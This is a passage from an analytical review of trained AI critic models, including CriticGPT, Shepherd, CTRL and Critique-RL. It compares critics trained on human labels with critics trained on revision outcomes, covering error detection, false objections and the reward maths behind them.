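McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code. Whenever the critic objected to an answer, a person reviewed it alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

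The fourfold difference may overstate how much the critiques helped reviewers find errors, because the two samples aren't matched. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT objected to, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. Suppose the critic objected to a quarter of the answers, and that quarter included every answer a second rater would mark down. The rate within that quarter would be 6% ÷ 0.25 = 24% even if reviewers saw no critiques. If the critic had objected to every answer, the samples would match, and the whole difference would come from reading the critiques. The paper doesn't report how often the critic objected. A second group of reviewers, rating the same answers without critiques, would have separated the effect of reading critiques from the effect of how the answers were selected.

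Flagging answers that deserve a second look is useful in itself. But reviewers had no known bug to check the critiques against, so a plausible but mistaken critique may have persuaded some of them to lower a rating.

### Looking for planted flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues could check for that kind of persuasion because they asked labelers to write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw and to describe the flaw. Other labelers then wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the model to use, edit or ignore. The labeler who wrote each misleading summary checked whether anyone had found the planted flaw and which of the other critiques were valid. Labelers also criticised honest summaries written by people and by the model.

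| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found any fault | 54% | 78% |

The first two percentages each have a standard error of five points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which suggests that labelers weren't simply accepting whatever the model produced. The critic helped labelers most in finding minor faults and omissions from the summary, but they also found more major and critical faults with it. Their instructions were to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and a full reading might have narrowed the gap.

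This experiment compares a label-trained critic with no critic. In a separate test, labelers judged whether critiques were helpful. The trained critic did better than InstructGPT-style models, which started from the same pre-trained model but were not trained on critiques. It did much worse than people. Two years later, CriticGPT outperformed human reviewers, though on a different task and with a much stronger starting model.

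### What Shepherd's evaluation measured

Shepherd's results are harder to use because Wang and colleagues at Meta didn't count how many known errors it found. They asked people which of two critiques could "point out key errors contained in the answer or provide constructive suggestions", so a critique could win on its suggestions alone. Across 352 test examples, Shepherd's win rate was 49.6% against ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5). Against SelFee and Alpaca, which have 7 billion parameters like Shepherd, it was 59.7% and 72.4%.

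People also scored each critique from 1 to 7. To score 6 or 7, a critique had to either identify the most important errors in a wrong answer or confirm a right answer and offer useful suggestions. A 4 meant the critique judged the answer correctly but added little else, and a 2 meant it misjudged the answer. Shepherd received more 7s than ChatGPT but also more 2s, so it gave better advice when its overall judgment was right but misjudged answers more often.

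GPT-4 scored the critiques too, and one of its mistakes shows why a model can't always replace human checking. Shepherd was the only critic that found the error in one answer, while the others accepted the answer. GPT-4 also missed the error, so it scored Shepherd's critique low and the others high.

### Verdicts from outcome-trained critics

Xie and colleagues used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to measure how well the CTRL critic told passing programs from failing ones on CodeContests. For failing programs, precision is the share of rejected programs that fail, and recall is the share of failing programs that the critic rejects. F1 for failing programs was 34.16% for the untrained critic, 41.26% after imitation and 45.02% after outcome training. For passing programs, it was 88.21%, 95.54% and 93.19%, respectively.

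Taken as printed, these scores mean that both stages of training made the critic better at spotting faulty programs. But the two headings have probably changed places. F1 for a class can be written as

F1 = 2r / (2r + e),

where r is the number of correct verdicts on that class and e is the number of wrong verdicts on either class. Because e is the same for both classes, the two scores together determine how 100 verdicts divide. For the critic after imitation, about 89 were correct verdicts on the class with the higher score, 3 were correct verdicts on the other class, and 8 were wrong. The class with the lower score can therefore make up no more than about 11 programs in 100. Yet 92% of the solver's first programs on this benchmark fail. If those were the programs tested, the lower scores must belong to the passing ones.

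The table gives the results of this calculation, assuming that 7.88% of the programs pass, as in the main experiment.

| | Untrained | After imitation | After outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts overall | 80% | 92% | 88% |
| Failing programs rejected | 81% | 96% | 90% |
| Passing programs accepted | 66% | 37% | 63% |

On this reading, outcome training taught the critic to leave correct programs alone and, as a result, to miss slightly more faulty ones. This fits the revision results, where most of the gain from outcome training came from the solver no longer breaking correct programs. The two training stages together did improve detection, since the untrained critic is the worst at rejecting failing programs, but the improvement came from imitating critiques based on test results. A critic that rejected every program would also score 92% overall.

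Xie and colleagues also tested CTRL on JudgeBench, where a model has to choose the correct one of two answers written by GPT-4o. CTRL wrote several critiques of each answer, and its choice was the answer it labelled "Correct" more often. CTRL chose correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and was competitive with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics as well as code, so its judgment carried over to subjects it hadn't trained on. The score depends only on the verdicts, so it doesn't measure whether the rest of each critique was accurate.

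RCO directly compares two training signals, but again only on judgments of whole answers. Yu and colleagues had their critics choose the better answer in each pair on RewardBench. The critic that started as LLaMA-3-8B scored 69.7% before training, 65.6% after critique-preference training and 77.6% after outcome training. The critique preferences came from a model, Qwen2.5-72B, so the 12-point gap isn't evidence about human labels. Outcome training was ahead for all five starting models, but its lead varied widely and was only 0.9 points for UltraCM, which had already been trained as a critic. Neither method trained the critics to compare answers, so learning to write useful critiques seems to have improved their judgment in general.

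Rewarding correct answers may do little by itself to improve error detection. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that criticises its own reasoning as it solves problems. After supervised fine-tuning, it recognised 11.4% of its wrong answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer and its format raised this to 21.2%, and adding a reward for accurate critiques raised it substantially further. This reward differs from CTRL's because the model judged its own work and never revised it. But Xi and colleagues also found they needed a separate reward for verdicts when they trained a critic on revisions.

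### Verdict, diagnosis and repair

A critic can detect that an answer is wrong, identify the error, or lead the solver to a correct revision, and it can do any one of these without the other two.

One of CTRL's published critiques concerns a puzzle about numbers arranged in a circle. The input records whether each neighbouring pair is equal, and the program must decide whether any set of numbers could fit. The only impossible case is a circle with exactly one unequal pair, because all the other pairs force every number to be the same. The solver's program assigns numbers around the circle and then checks the last against the first. CTRL correctly rejected the program, but explained that this final check might fail because of inconsistencies introduced earlier. In fact, the check seems unable to fail, because the loop's last step overwrites the first number to fit the last one, so the program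 accepts every input.

CTRL then suggested a different method that solves the puzzle, which is to group the positions that must be equal and look for an unequal pair inside a group. A solver that followed this advice would pass the tests, so the critic would earn full reward for a critique with a correct verdict and a good repair but a poor diagnosis.

Label-trained critics make the same kind of mistake. In an example from the Shepherd paper, the question is what frogs eat. The reference answer mentions only insects, while the answer being critiqued lists insects and other small invertebrates and adds that some species eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. Shepherd marked this answer as inaccurate, which agreed with the reference, but its suggested correction was further from the reference because it described some species as herbivores that live mainly on plants.

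CTRL's first stage trained the critic to skip the diagnosis and ask for a fresh start when a program failed every test. A new attempt may succeed, but this advice doesn't identify the error. A solver may also correct itself without a critique. On the sorting task, direct refinement came within a few lists of RL4F's result.

A model's accuracy at judging whether an answer is flawed can overstate or understate its ability to identify the flaws. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognise flawed answers without being able to explain the flaws, and they saw no clear evidence that this gap was shrinking in larger models. McAleese and colleagues found many cases of the reverse. Critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier for detecting altered code was most confidently wrong.

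Benchmarks have this problem too. *RealCritic* (2025) describes a human check that found an earlier critique benchmark had classed about 30% of low-quality critiques as high quality. It proposes scoring a critique by whether it leads to a correct answer. That is a better test of usefulness, but it would still give the circle critique the top score.

### Tests that locate the error

ProcessBench is a stricter test because the critic must locate any error in a step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem. According to *PRMBench* (2025), it contains 3,400 cases with human annotations. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that every step was right. The main score is the harmonic mean of how often the critic finds the first wrong step in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a correct one. A critic with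 60% accuracy on faulty solutions and 90% on correct ones would score 72, and one that accepted every solution would score 0.

The two versions of *RefCritic* averaged 68 and 77 on ProcessBench, ahead of most earlier models, including some trained on labels for individual steps. Their reinforcement learning used no such labels, so this is the best evidence that a reward based partly on revisions can teach a critic to locate real errors. But the critics were also rewarded for correct verdicts, and their critiques grew much longer during training, in one case from about 500 tokens to 3,500. Either could account for some of the improvement. *DeepCritic* (2025) uses the same kind of test for a critic rewarded only for its final judgment, so a critic can be trained for this task without revisions.

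A critic can point to the right step without explaining what is wrong with it. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tests models that judge pairs of answers, sets a higher standard by counting an explanation only if it names the specific error planted in the wrong answer. A general remark that the other answer is more accurate scores zero, and so does an objection to something else. This rule could penalise a judge for finding a second real error, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether each explanation qualifies. But the test assesses the diagnosis separately from the verdict, which the published tests of CTRL and RCO don't do.

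No published test of this kind seems to include both an outcome-trained critic and one trained on human critiques. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides material that such a test could use, including solutions with and without flaws, annotated by experts. For now, the evidence of finding real bugs in short programs is stronger for CriticGPT than for outcome-trained critics, because people checked CriticGPT's critiques against known bugs. Outcome-trained critics may do better on problems where tests reveal faults that human raters would miss, but good verdicts and successful revisions can't establish that.

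## Which kind of critic raises fewer false objections?

Human raters can mark a critique down for a false claim even if nobody acts on it. An outcome reward falls only if the false claim leads the solver to a worse answer. Label-trained critics should therefore make fewer false objections, but nobody seems to have counted them for both kinds of critic on the same answers. CriticGPT's developers asked people which critiques contained invented bugs. The developers of outcome-trained critics counted how many correct answers became wrong after revision, which measures the harm critiques did rather than whether their objections were true.

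### What ratings did for CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues found that, on code with natural bugs, contractors working alone raised the fewest false objections and nitpicks, followed by contractors with CriticGPT's help, CriticGPT by itself, and ChatGPT. Training on ratings substantially reduced the model's rate, but the researchers still called it "quite high", and it stayed well above the human rate.

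People may owe part of their lead to saying less. The rating form asks whether a critique contains at least one fake problem. If each claim is false with probability q, independently of the others, a critique with k claims contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, a critique with two claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a critique with five has a 41% chance. Contractors made fewer comments than the models, so a smaller share of their critiques would have contained a false claim even if their individual comments had been no more reliable.

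Two of the published samples show what raters had to judge. In the `/safedir` task, CriticGPT also complained that the code opens files only for reading, which "ignores potential use-cases needing write". That is true, but the task didn't ask for writing, so the complaint is a nitpick. In the other sample, a person had written functions that encrypt and decrypt text with the Python library pycryptodome. CriticGPT pointed out a real weakness, that the code ignores the authentication tag, which reveals whether anyone has altered the encrypted message. It also objected that the code imports `Crypto` instead of the library's "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`.

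According to the paper, at least one comment on this program is a false objection, but the paper doesn't identify which. The complaint about the name is more likely to be false, because pycryptodome installs as `Crypto`, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a sister package. A rater would need to know the library or look it up to notice this.

Inserted bugs don't help raters much in spotting false objections. Raters can use a bug's description to check whether a critique found that bug, but not to check the critique's other claims. This may be one reason contractors agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique had caught the known bug. The critic also received no penalty for an invented bug if the rater missed or forgave it.

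However, the reward model did learn to distinguish accurate critiques from inaccurate ones to some extent. When McAleese and colleagues checked ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, they tried starting with those whose critiques the reward model scored highest. Those critiques were more likely to reveal a problem and less likely to contain a false objection.

### Trading coverage against invented bugs

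CriticGPT's search has a setting that rewards longer critiques. The researchers varied this setting and plotted how often contractors judged the critiques comprehensive against how often the critiques made spurious claims. As the average critique grew from two highlights to five, it covered more of the serious problems but also made more spurious claims.

The best point on the curve depends on what the critiques are for. McAleese and colleagues wanted them to improve the human ratings used to train ChatGPT, but they didn't know which point would do that best. Finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a new model for every point, which was too expensive.

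Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious, which made its claims about natural bugs much more precise than those of the production version of ChatGPT. But caution alone isn't evidence of good judgment, because a critic could avoid all false objections by never objecting.

A test with ChatGPT gives better evidence that the critic learned something from the ratings. The researchers used the same search and reward model to choose among ChatGPT's critiques. This made the critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's. Even at the shortest setting, they averaged four highlights, compared with two for CriticGPT. Matching CriticGPT's precision therefore required training the critic itself on the ratings, as well as filtering its drafts with a reward model trained on them.

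### Adding a person

A person can remove a critic's false objections. In the team experiments, contractors started from a form prefilled with CriticGPT's critique. They commonly kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. They could also run the code, which can quickly show whether a claimed bug exists.

The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They also contained fewer false objections and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, and no search setting gave CriticGPT the same coverage with so few. But the teams still made more false objections than people working alone, so the contractors evidently failed to remove some of the critic's mistakes. McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug can mislead people into errors they would otherwise have avoided.

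OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, reports that a second trainer preferred the team's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. The paper gives 60.4%. CriticGPT's critique alone was preferred to the same kind of human critique 62.8% of the time, and the margins of error overlap. So the teams removed many spurious claims without any visible gain in overall preference. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests that contractors lowered their overall ratings only mildly for false objections. CriticGPT's reward model learned to predict those same overall ratings.

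### What CTRL's regression rates leave out

For outcome-trained critics, the nearest available measure of false objections is the regression rate, the share of all programs that were right at first and wrong after the solver revised them. On CodeContests, Xie and colleagues measured a rate of 3.03% with the CTRL critic after imitation training and 0.85% after outcome training. Since only 7.88% of the first programs were right, the solver broke 38% of the right programs after feedback from the imitation-trained critic and 11% after feedback from the outcome-trained critic.

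These percentages are based on few programs. They are consistent with 165 problems attempted five times each, which would mean that 65 of the first programs were right, and that 25 of those broke in one case and 7 in the other. The drop from 25 to 7 is large, but it's less certain than it would be with 65 independent programs, because the five runs repeat the same problems.

The other two benchmarks have many more correct programs that revision could break. The table shows regression rates, as shares of all programs, after one and five rounds of critique and revision. The solver is the one used in CTRL's training.

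| Critic | Rounds | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 1.82% | 0.89% | 3.49% |
| Untrained | 5 | 2.42% | 3.04% | 5.61% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 2.06% | 0.54% | 4.18% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2.42% | 2.50% | 7.57% |
| CTRL | 1 | 0.85% | 0.71% | 1.43% |
| CTRL | 5 | 0.85% | 0.89% | 2.38% |

The rate at which revision broke correct programs grew over repeated rounds with the other critics, but grew much less with CTRL. On CodeContests, CTRL's rate rose from 0.85% to 0.97% in the second round and returned to 0.85% in the third. The rate can fall because a later round may repair a program that an earlier one broke. Revision also stops as soon as the critic judges a program correct, so a critic that approves most correct programs early exposes few of them to further changes.

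A critic can make many false objections and still have a low regression rate. If the critic falsely claims that a correct version of `largest` skips the last number, the solver may ignore the claim or rewrite the loop correctly, and neither counts as a regression.

CTRL's verdicts suggest that this happens often. Rejecting a correct program is itself a false objection, so the share of correct programs that a critic rejects can be compared with the share that the solver then breaks. The first row below is based on reading CTRL's verdict scores with the headings "passed" and "failed" swapped, so that 7.88% of the programs pass.

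| CodeContests | Untrained | After imitation | After outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right programs the critic rejected | 34% | 63% | 37% |
| Right programs the solver then broke | 23% | 38% | 11% |

The outcome-trained critic rejected about the same share of correct programs as the untrained critic, but the solver broke fewer than half as many. If these figures are sound, outcome training undid the harm that imitation had done to the critic's verdicts, leaving false rejections about as common as before any training but less harmful. The estimate depends on a reconstruction and a small number of correct programs, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

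The regression rate can also overstate how often a critic raises false objections. If a critic correctly says that `n` is a poor variable name, and the solver renames it in only two of three places, a correct program breaks even though the critique contained no false claim.

The critic's learned ability to avoid harm carried over only partly to another solver, perhaps because solvers differ in which false objections they accept. With GPT-4o as the solver, the regression rate on CodeContests after one round of feedback was 2.55% with CTRL, 3.88% with the untrained critic and 1.94% when GPT-4o criticised its own work. CTRL had the lowest rate of the three on MBPP+, at 0.37%, but the highest on LiveCodeBench, at 1.07%.

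Xi and colleagues report a similar result on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Their smaller solver got 50.00% right at first, but only 46.46% after feedback from a critic trained to imitate model-written critiques. With critics trained further on revision outcomes, it got 51.18% (PPO) and 53.54% (GRPO) right after revision. The imitating critic's verdicts were correct 61.97% of the time, compared with 58.44% for the PPO critic and 62.20% for the GRPO critic. Accuracy after revision was therefore five to seven points higher with the further-trained critics, although they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The test set has only 254 questions, so a difference of three or four points could be chance.

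### Three rewards and two ways to fail

The outcome reward can put more weight on correcting wrong answers or on preserving right ones. Xi and colleagues tried three versions of this reward on GSM8K mathematics problems in preliminary experiments for *Critique-RL*. The solver and the critic both started as Qwen2.5-3B, and the solver first learned to revise its answers according to critiques.

Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with y the first answer and y′ the revision. The rewards were:

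- **Revision reward:** R(y′)
- **Change reward:** R(y′) − R(y)
- **Repair-weighted reward:** 1 if the revision repairs a wrong answer, 0.2 if it keeps a right answer right, and 0 if the revision is wrong

Xi and colleagues report that the revision reward and the change reward both made the critic too cautious. The solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it repaired hardly any more of the wrong ones, because the critic's feedback encouraged it to leave its answers alone. The repair-weighted reward made the critic too aggressive. The solver repaired more wrong answers, but the critic's feedback was still almost as likely to turn right answers wrong.

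With each of the three rewards, the critic's verdicts became more accurate on either right answers or wrong answers and less accurate on the other kind. The critic became more likely to approve or more likely to object, but no better at telling when an objection was justified. The effects were modest, as the scales of the published charts run only from 1.8% to 2.6% for regressions and from 8% to 12% for corrections.

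The change reward produced the same caution as the revision reward, even though only the change reward gives a negative score for breaking a right answer. The full set of scores explains why.

| First answer → revision | Revision reward | Change reward | Repair-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

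The revision reward and the change reward differ only by R(y), the first answer's score, which is fixed before the critic writes anything. When the first answer is right, keeping it right earns one point more than breaking it under both the revision reward (1 against 0) and the change reward (0 against −1). When the first answer is wrong, repairing it earns one point more than failing to repair it under both rewards.

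This makes their average effect on training identical. The change reward adds −R(y) ∇ log π(c | x, y) to each update. Averaged over the critiques that the critic might write, the extra term is

−R(y) Σ π(c | x, y) ∇ log π(c | x, y) = −R(y) ∇ Σ π(c | x, y) = −R(y) ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sum runs over all possible critiques. The middle step holds because π ∇ log π equals ∇π, and the last because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting R(y) can make individual updates more or less noisy, but it can't change their average direction.

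A later experiment fits this result, at least on mathematics. Xi and colleagues added a separate reward for correct verdicts and tried each of the three rewards alongside it. Solvers reached 48.6% on the MATH benchmark with the revision reward and 48.2% with the change reward. On AQuA the figures were 56.7% and 53.9%, a difference of seven questions. The researchers suggest that the revision reward did slightly better because it directly targets final accuracy, but the change reward targets it equally, so chance is a more likely explanation.

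The repair-weighted reward is different because a critic earns only 0.2 points more for keeping a right answer right than for breaking it. Repairing a wrong answer still earns a full point, so one repair offsets the loss from five broken answers.

### When it pays to object

An invented example shows how these rewards lead to caution or aggression. Suppose the critic can approve an answer, which leaves it unchanged, or object to it. An objection leads the solver to fix a wrong answer with probability 0.3 and to break a right answer with the same probability. The critic isn't sure whether the answer is wrong, and p is the probability that it is.

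Under the revision reward, approval earns 1 − p on average, because the answer stays right if it was right. An objection earns 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p). The difference is

0.3p − 0.3(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 50%. Under the repair-weighted reward, approval earns 0.2(1 − p) and an objection earns 0.3p + 0.2 × 0.7(1 − p). The difference is now

0.3p − 0.06(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 0.06/0.36, or about 17%.

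| Chance that the answer is wrong | Revision reward: approve / object | Repair-weighted reward: approve / object |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 / 0.66 | 0.180 / 0.156 |
| 34% | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.132 / 0.194 |
| 60% | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.080 / 0.236 |

The middle row is close to the situation on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-3B answered 66.03% of the test problems correctly in the main experiments of Xi and colleagues. A critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would score highest by approving every answer under the revision reward and objecting to every answer under the repair-weighted reward. Real critics have some ability to judge answers, and the probabilities of 0.3 are made up, but the researchers saw each reward shift critics in the same direction as in this example.

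More generally, let f be the probability that an objection fixes a wrong answer, b the probability that it breaks a right one, and w the value of keeping a right answer compared with making a repair. Objecting pays when

p > wb / (f + wb).

Here w is 1 for the revision reward and the change reward, and 0.2 for the repair-weighted reward. If the solver never breaks a right answer, b and the threshold are both 0. The critic then loses no reward for false objections, so it earns the most by objecting whenever there's any chance of an error. A solver that resists false objections is good for the user, but it also removes the critic's incentive to stop raising them.

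If the solver can rarely act on an objection, f is small and the threshold rises. With f at 0.05 and b still at 0.3, the threshold under the revision reward is 86%, so a critic that is 80% sure of a real error would get a higher expected reward by approving the answer.

The same formula shows when a critic is worth using. On CodeContests, CTRL's critic after imitation training led the solver to fix about 4% of wrong programs and break 38% of right ones. At those rates, its feedback raises accuracy only if more than about 91% of the programs are wrong. In the test, 92% were wrong, so the critic barely improved the pass rate. On a set of easier problems, the same rates would have lowered the pass rate.

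With human labels, how sure a critic must be before it should object doesn't depend on the solver. If a rater gave one point for a true objection, took one away for a false one and gave nothing for approval, objecting would raise the critic's expected score whenever it was more than 50% sure, however readily the solver changed its answers. Doubling the penalty would raise the threshold to 67%. This is the main advantage of human labels for reducing false objections, but it depends on raters recognising them. If raters notice only half of the false objections, the doubled penalty averages one point per false objection, the same as the original penalty.

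### What the measures can and can't compare

The comparisons of CriticGPT with ChatGPT and of CTRL before and after outcome training are each useful within their own study, but the figures from one can't be compared with those from the other because they count different things on different sets of programs. CriticGPT's figure is the share of critiques with at least one invented problem, in tests where every program had a known bug. CTRL's regression rate covers only programs that were correct to begin with.

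A critic's verdicts partly measure its false objections. When a critic rejects a right answer, its critique contains at least one false claim, so the rate of false objections to right answers is at least the rate at which the critic rejects them. The true rate may be higher, because a critic can approve a program and still complain about a fault that isn't there. Verdicts also can't be used to detect false claims about faulty programs, such as CTRL's claim that the substring program didn't consider every substring.

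The evaluation by Yu and colleagues comes closest to a human check on an outcome-trained critic. But the evaluators only explained why they preferred one critique to another and didn't count false claims. None of the critics in the comparison had been trained on human ratings.

The appropriate measure also depends on who reads the critique. If only a solver reads it, a false objection that changes nothing wastes little more than computation. But a programmer might waste ten minutes looking for an invented bug, even if the code doesn't change.

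## Do the two kinds of training work better together?

Critics trained on two signals have generally done better than critics trained on one, but often neither signal came from people. RL4F is an exception, because its critic first imitated human critiques of plans and summaries and was then trained on the results of revisions. That experiment measured what outcome training adds to human critiques. Measuring what the human critiques contributed would require a second critic that started from critiques written by a model.

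Other projects combined training signals differently. Xi and colleagues rewarded correct verdicts and good revisions, using answer keys to judge both. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 assess critiques using severity scores set by people, then dropped the preferences that revision results didn't support. Two projects from 2026 rewarded models for choosing the better of two answers and for making the same points as human critiques.

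### Verdicts first, then revisions

Xi and colleagues had found that rewards based only on revisions made critics too cautious or too aggressive. Their method, Critique-RL, therefore trains the critic in two stages after imitation. The critic judges each step of a solution and then gives a verdict on the whole answer. Let v(c) be 1 if critique c calls the answer right and 0 if it calls it wrong. The verdict reward is

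D(c) = 1 if v(c) = R(y), and 0 otherwise,

where R(y) is the first answer's true score. Stage one maximises the average of

D(c) − β KL(π₀, π).

Here π₀ is the critic after imitation, and KL measures how far the current critic π has moved from it. The solver writes the first answer but doesn't revise it. In stage two the solver does revise, and training maximises the average of

R(y′) + β₁ D(c) − β₂ KL(π₁, π),

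where π₁ is the critic at the end of stage one. The last two terms keep the verdicts accurate while the critic learns to give more useful advice.

The verdict term changes when it pays to object. Suppose again that an objection fixes a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a right one with probability b, and that the answer is wrong with probability p. Leaving out the KL penalty, an objection earns more than approval by

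(f + β₁)p − (b + β₁)(1 − p),

so objecting pays when p > (b + β₁) / (f + b + 2β₁). The table gives this threshold for two invented solvers.

| Solver | Revision reward alone | β₁ = 0.2 | β₁ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely repairs answers (f = 0.05, b = 0.3) | 86% | 67% | 56% |
| Never breaks right answers (f = 0.3, b = 0) | 0% | 29% | 43% |

As β₁ grows, both thresholds move towards 50%, whatever the solver does with objections. A human rater who gave a point for each true objection and took one away for each false one would also produce a 50% threshold. An answer key can therefore replace raters in discouraging the critic from rejecting right answers, but not in checking whether the critic's reasons are true. Xi and colleagues give β₁ as 0.2 in one part of the paper and 0.9 in another, but found their results weren't sensitive to it.

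### What the second reward added

Xi and colleagues trained critics on three sets of mathematics problems (MATH, GSM8K and AQuA). They also tested the critics on two new sets, SVAMP, which contains word problems, and TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, engineering, physics and finance. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct after revision when the solver and critic both started as Qwen2.5-7B.

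| Critic's training | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, no revision | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 | 80.3 | 19.4 |
| Imitation | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 | 83.0 | 20.5 |
| Revision reward with PPO | 52.34 | 80.82 | 63.39 | 84.0 | 20.0 |
| Revision reward with GRPO | 53.86 | 81.35 | 64.96 | 85.1 | 21.1 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 87.72 | 65.75 | 89.7 | 21.4 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 9.02% on the first three sets and 5.70% on the two new ones. These are average percentage-point gains over the solver's first answers, so they include anything the solver would have gained from direct refinement. The lead over the critic trained with GRPO, which follows CTRL's method, is a better measure of what the verdict reward added. That lead averages 3.90 points on the first three sets and 2.45 on the new ones, though on AQuA it is only two questions.

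Xi and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, using the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The first and third rows below come from their main results for the same model.

| Training after imitation | MATH accuracy | MATH verdicts | AQuA accuracy | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| Stage one only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Revision reward only (GRPO) | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
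| Stage two only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Both stages, no verdict reward or KL penalty in stage two | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

On MATH, the verdict reward and the revision reward each raised accuracy by about two points over imitation when used alone, and the full method raised it by 4.4 points. Stage one made the critic's verdicts 12 points more accurate, but revised answers improved by only 1.7 points.

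Most of the benefit on MATH came from using both rewards, whatever their order. Stage two includes both, and it reached 47.6% accuracy without stage one. The full method scored a point higher, which may partly reflect longer training, since each stage lasted 500 steps. Running both stages a second time raised accuracy to 51.0%.

The advice itself also seems to have improved. In a separate test, an answer key supplied the verdicts, so the critic only had to give useful feedback. All the critics led to better results, and the one trained with Critique-RL still led to the best ones.

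### Critics that may approve almost everything

Xi and colleagues also paired their 7-billion-parameter critics with two stronger solvers, Qwen2.5-72B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The table compares the critics' verdict accuracy with the share of first answers that were right, which is the score a critic would get by approving every answer.

| Solver and test | First answers right | Imitation | Revision reward (GRPO) | Critique-RL |
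|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained solver, MATH-500 | 84.60% | 83.40% | 84.80% | 93.00% |
| R1-trained solver, TheoremQA | 21.63% | 24.38% | 21.25% | 51.13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 79.14% | 80.20% | 79.40% | 89.20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, TheoremQA | 21.38% | 23.00% | 21.13% | 46.63% |

The critics without a verdict reward scored within three points of that figure every time, whether most of the answers were right or wrong. They were probably approving nearly every answer. The verdict reward clearly helped, but on TheoremQA even Critique-RL's critic did worse than one that rejected every answer, which would have scored about 78%.

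With the R1-trained solver, accuracy on TheoremQA still rose from 21.63% to 29.00% after feedback from the GRPO critic. If that critic approved almost everything, most of the gain must have come from the second attempt, not the advice. Critique-RL's critic raised accuracy only slightly more, to 30.38%. With Qwen2.5-72B as the solver, a second attempt by itself helped much less. Critique-RL's critic added 1.20 points on MATH-500 and 2.13 on TheoremQA, while every other critic added less than half a point.

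Summaries can't be checked against a single correct answer, so Xi and colleagues used a reward model to score them. The critic predicted each summary's score and received a higher reward the closer its prediction was. Training reduced the critic's average error from 2.77 points to 0.98, and the revised summaries scored 0.87 points higher than with an untrained critic. However, the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so the critic may partly have learned the quirks of that model's scoring.

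### Filtering preferences by what happened next

Lan and colleagues combined the signals before training, by using revision results to clean up a set of critique preferences. They call the whole method MultiCritique. Four language models, including GPT-4, criticised the same answer. Each critique listed flaws in the answer, with the location, a description and a suggested fix for each.

GPT-4 then sorted every point into one of seven quality categories, which people had defined and given severity scores from 1 to 5. Each critique's total was the sum of its points' scores, and lower totals were better. GPT-4 also merged the sound points into a fifth critique, which automatically received a total of 0. Two critiques formed a preference pair if their totals differed by more than 5.

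GPT-4 often misjudges critiques, so the team checked every pair against revisions. Four models with 7 billion parameters each revised the answer eight times after each critique, which gave 32 revisions per critique. A reward model scored these, except in mathematics, where the team compared them with the known answers. A pair stayed in the data only if

average R(y′) after c⁺ > average R(y′) after c⁻,

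where c⁺ is the critique that GPT-4's classification favoured. The team dropped the other pairs instead of reversing them. This removes many wrong preferences, but it can't remove all the uninformative ones. If two critiques are equally useful, chance decides which average is higher, and about half of such pairs survive.

The remaining 19,700 pairs trained a reward model, which then trained a critic with PPO. This is close to CriticGPT's method, except that GPT-4 and revision results replace the contractors' rankings. The table shows the critic's results on the CriticEval benchmark, with and without the filter.

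| Critic | Correlation with human scores | Critique rating | Revisions passing | Revision rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58.15 | 5.71 | 19.33% | 5.78 |
| Then PPO, unfiltered pairs | 63.05 | 4.84 | 18.79% | 5.99 |
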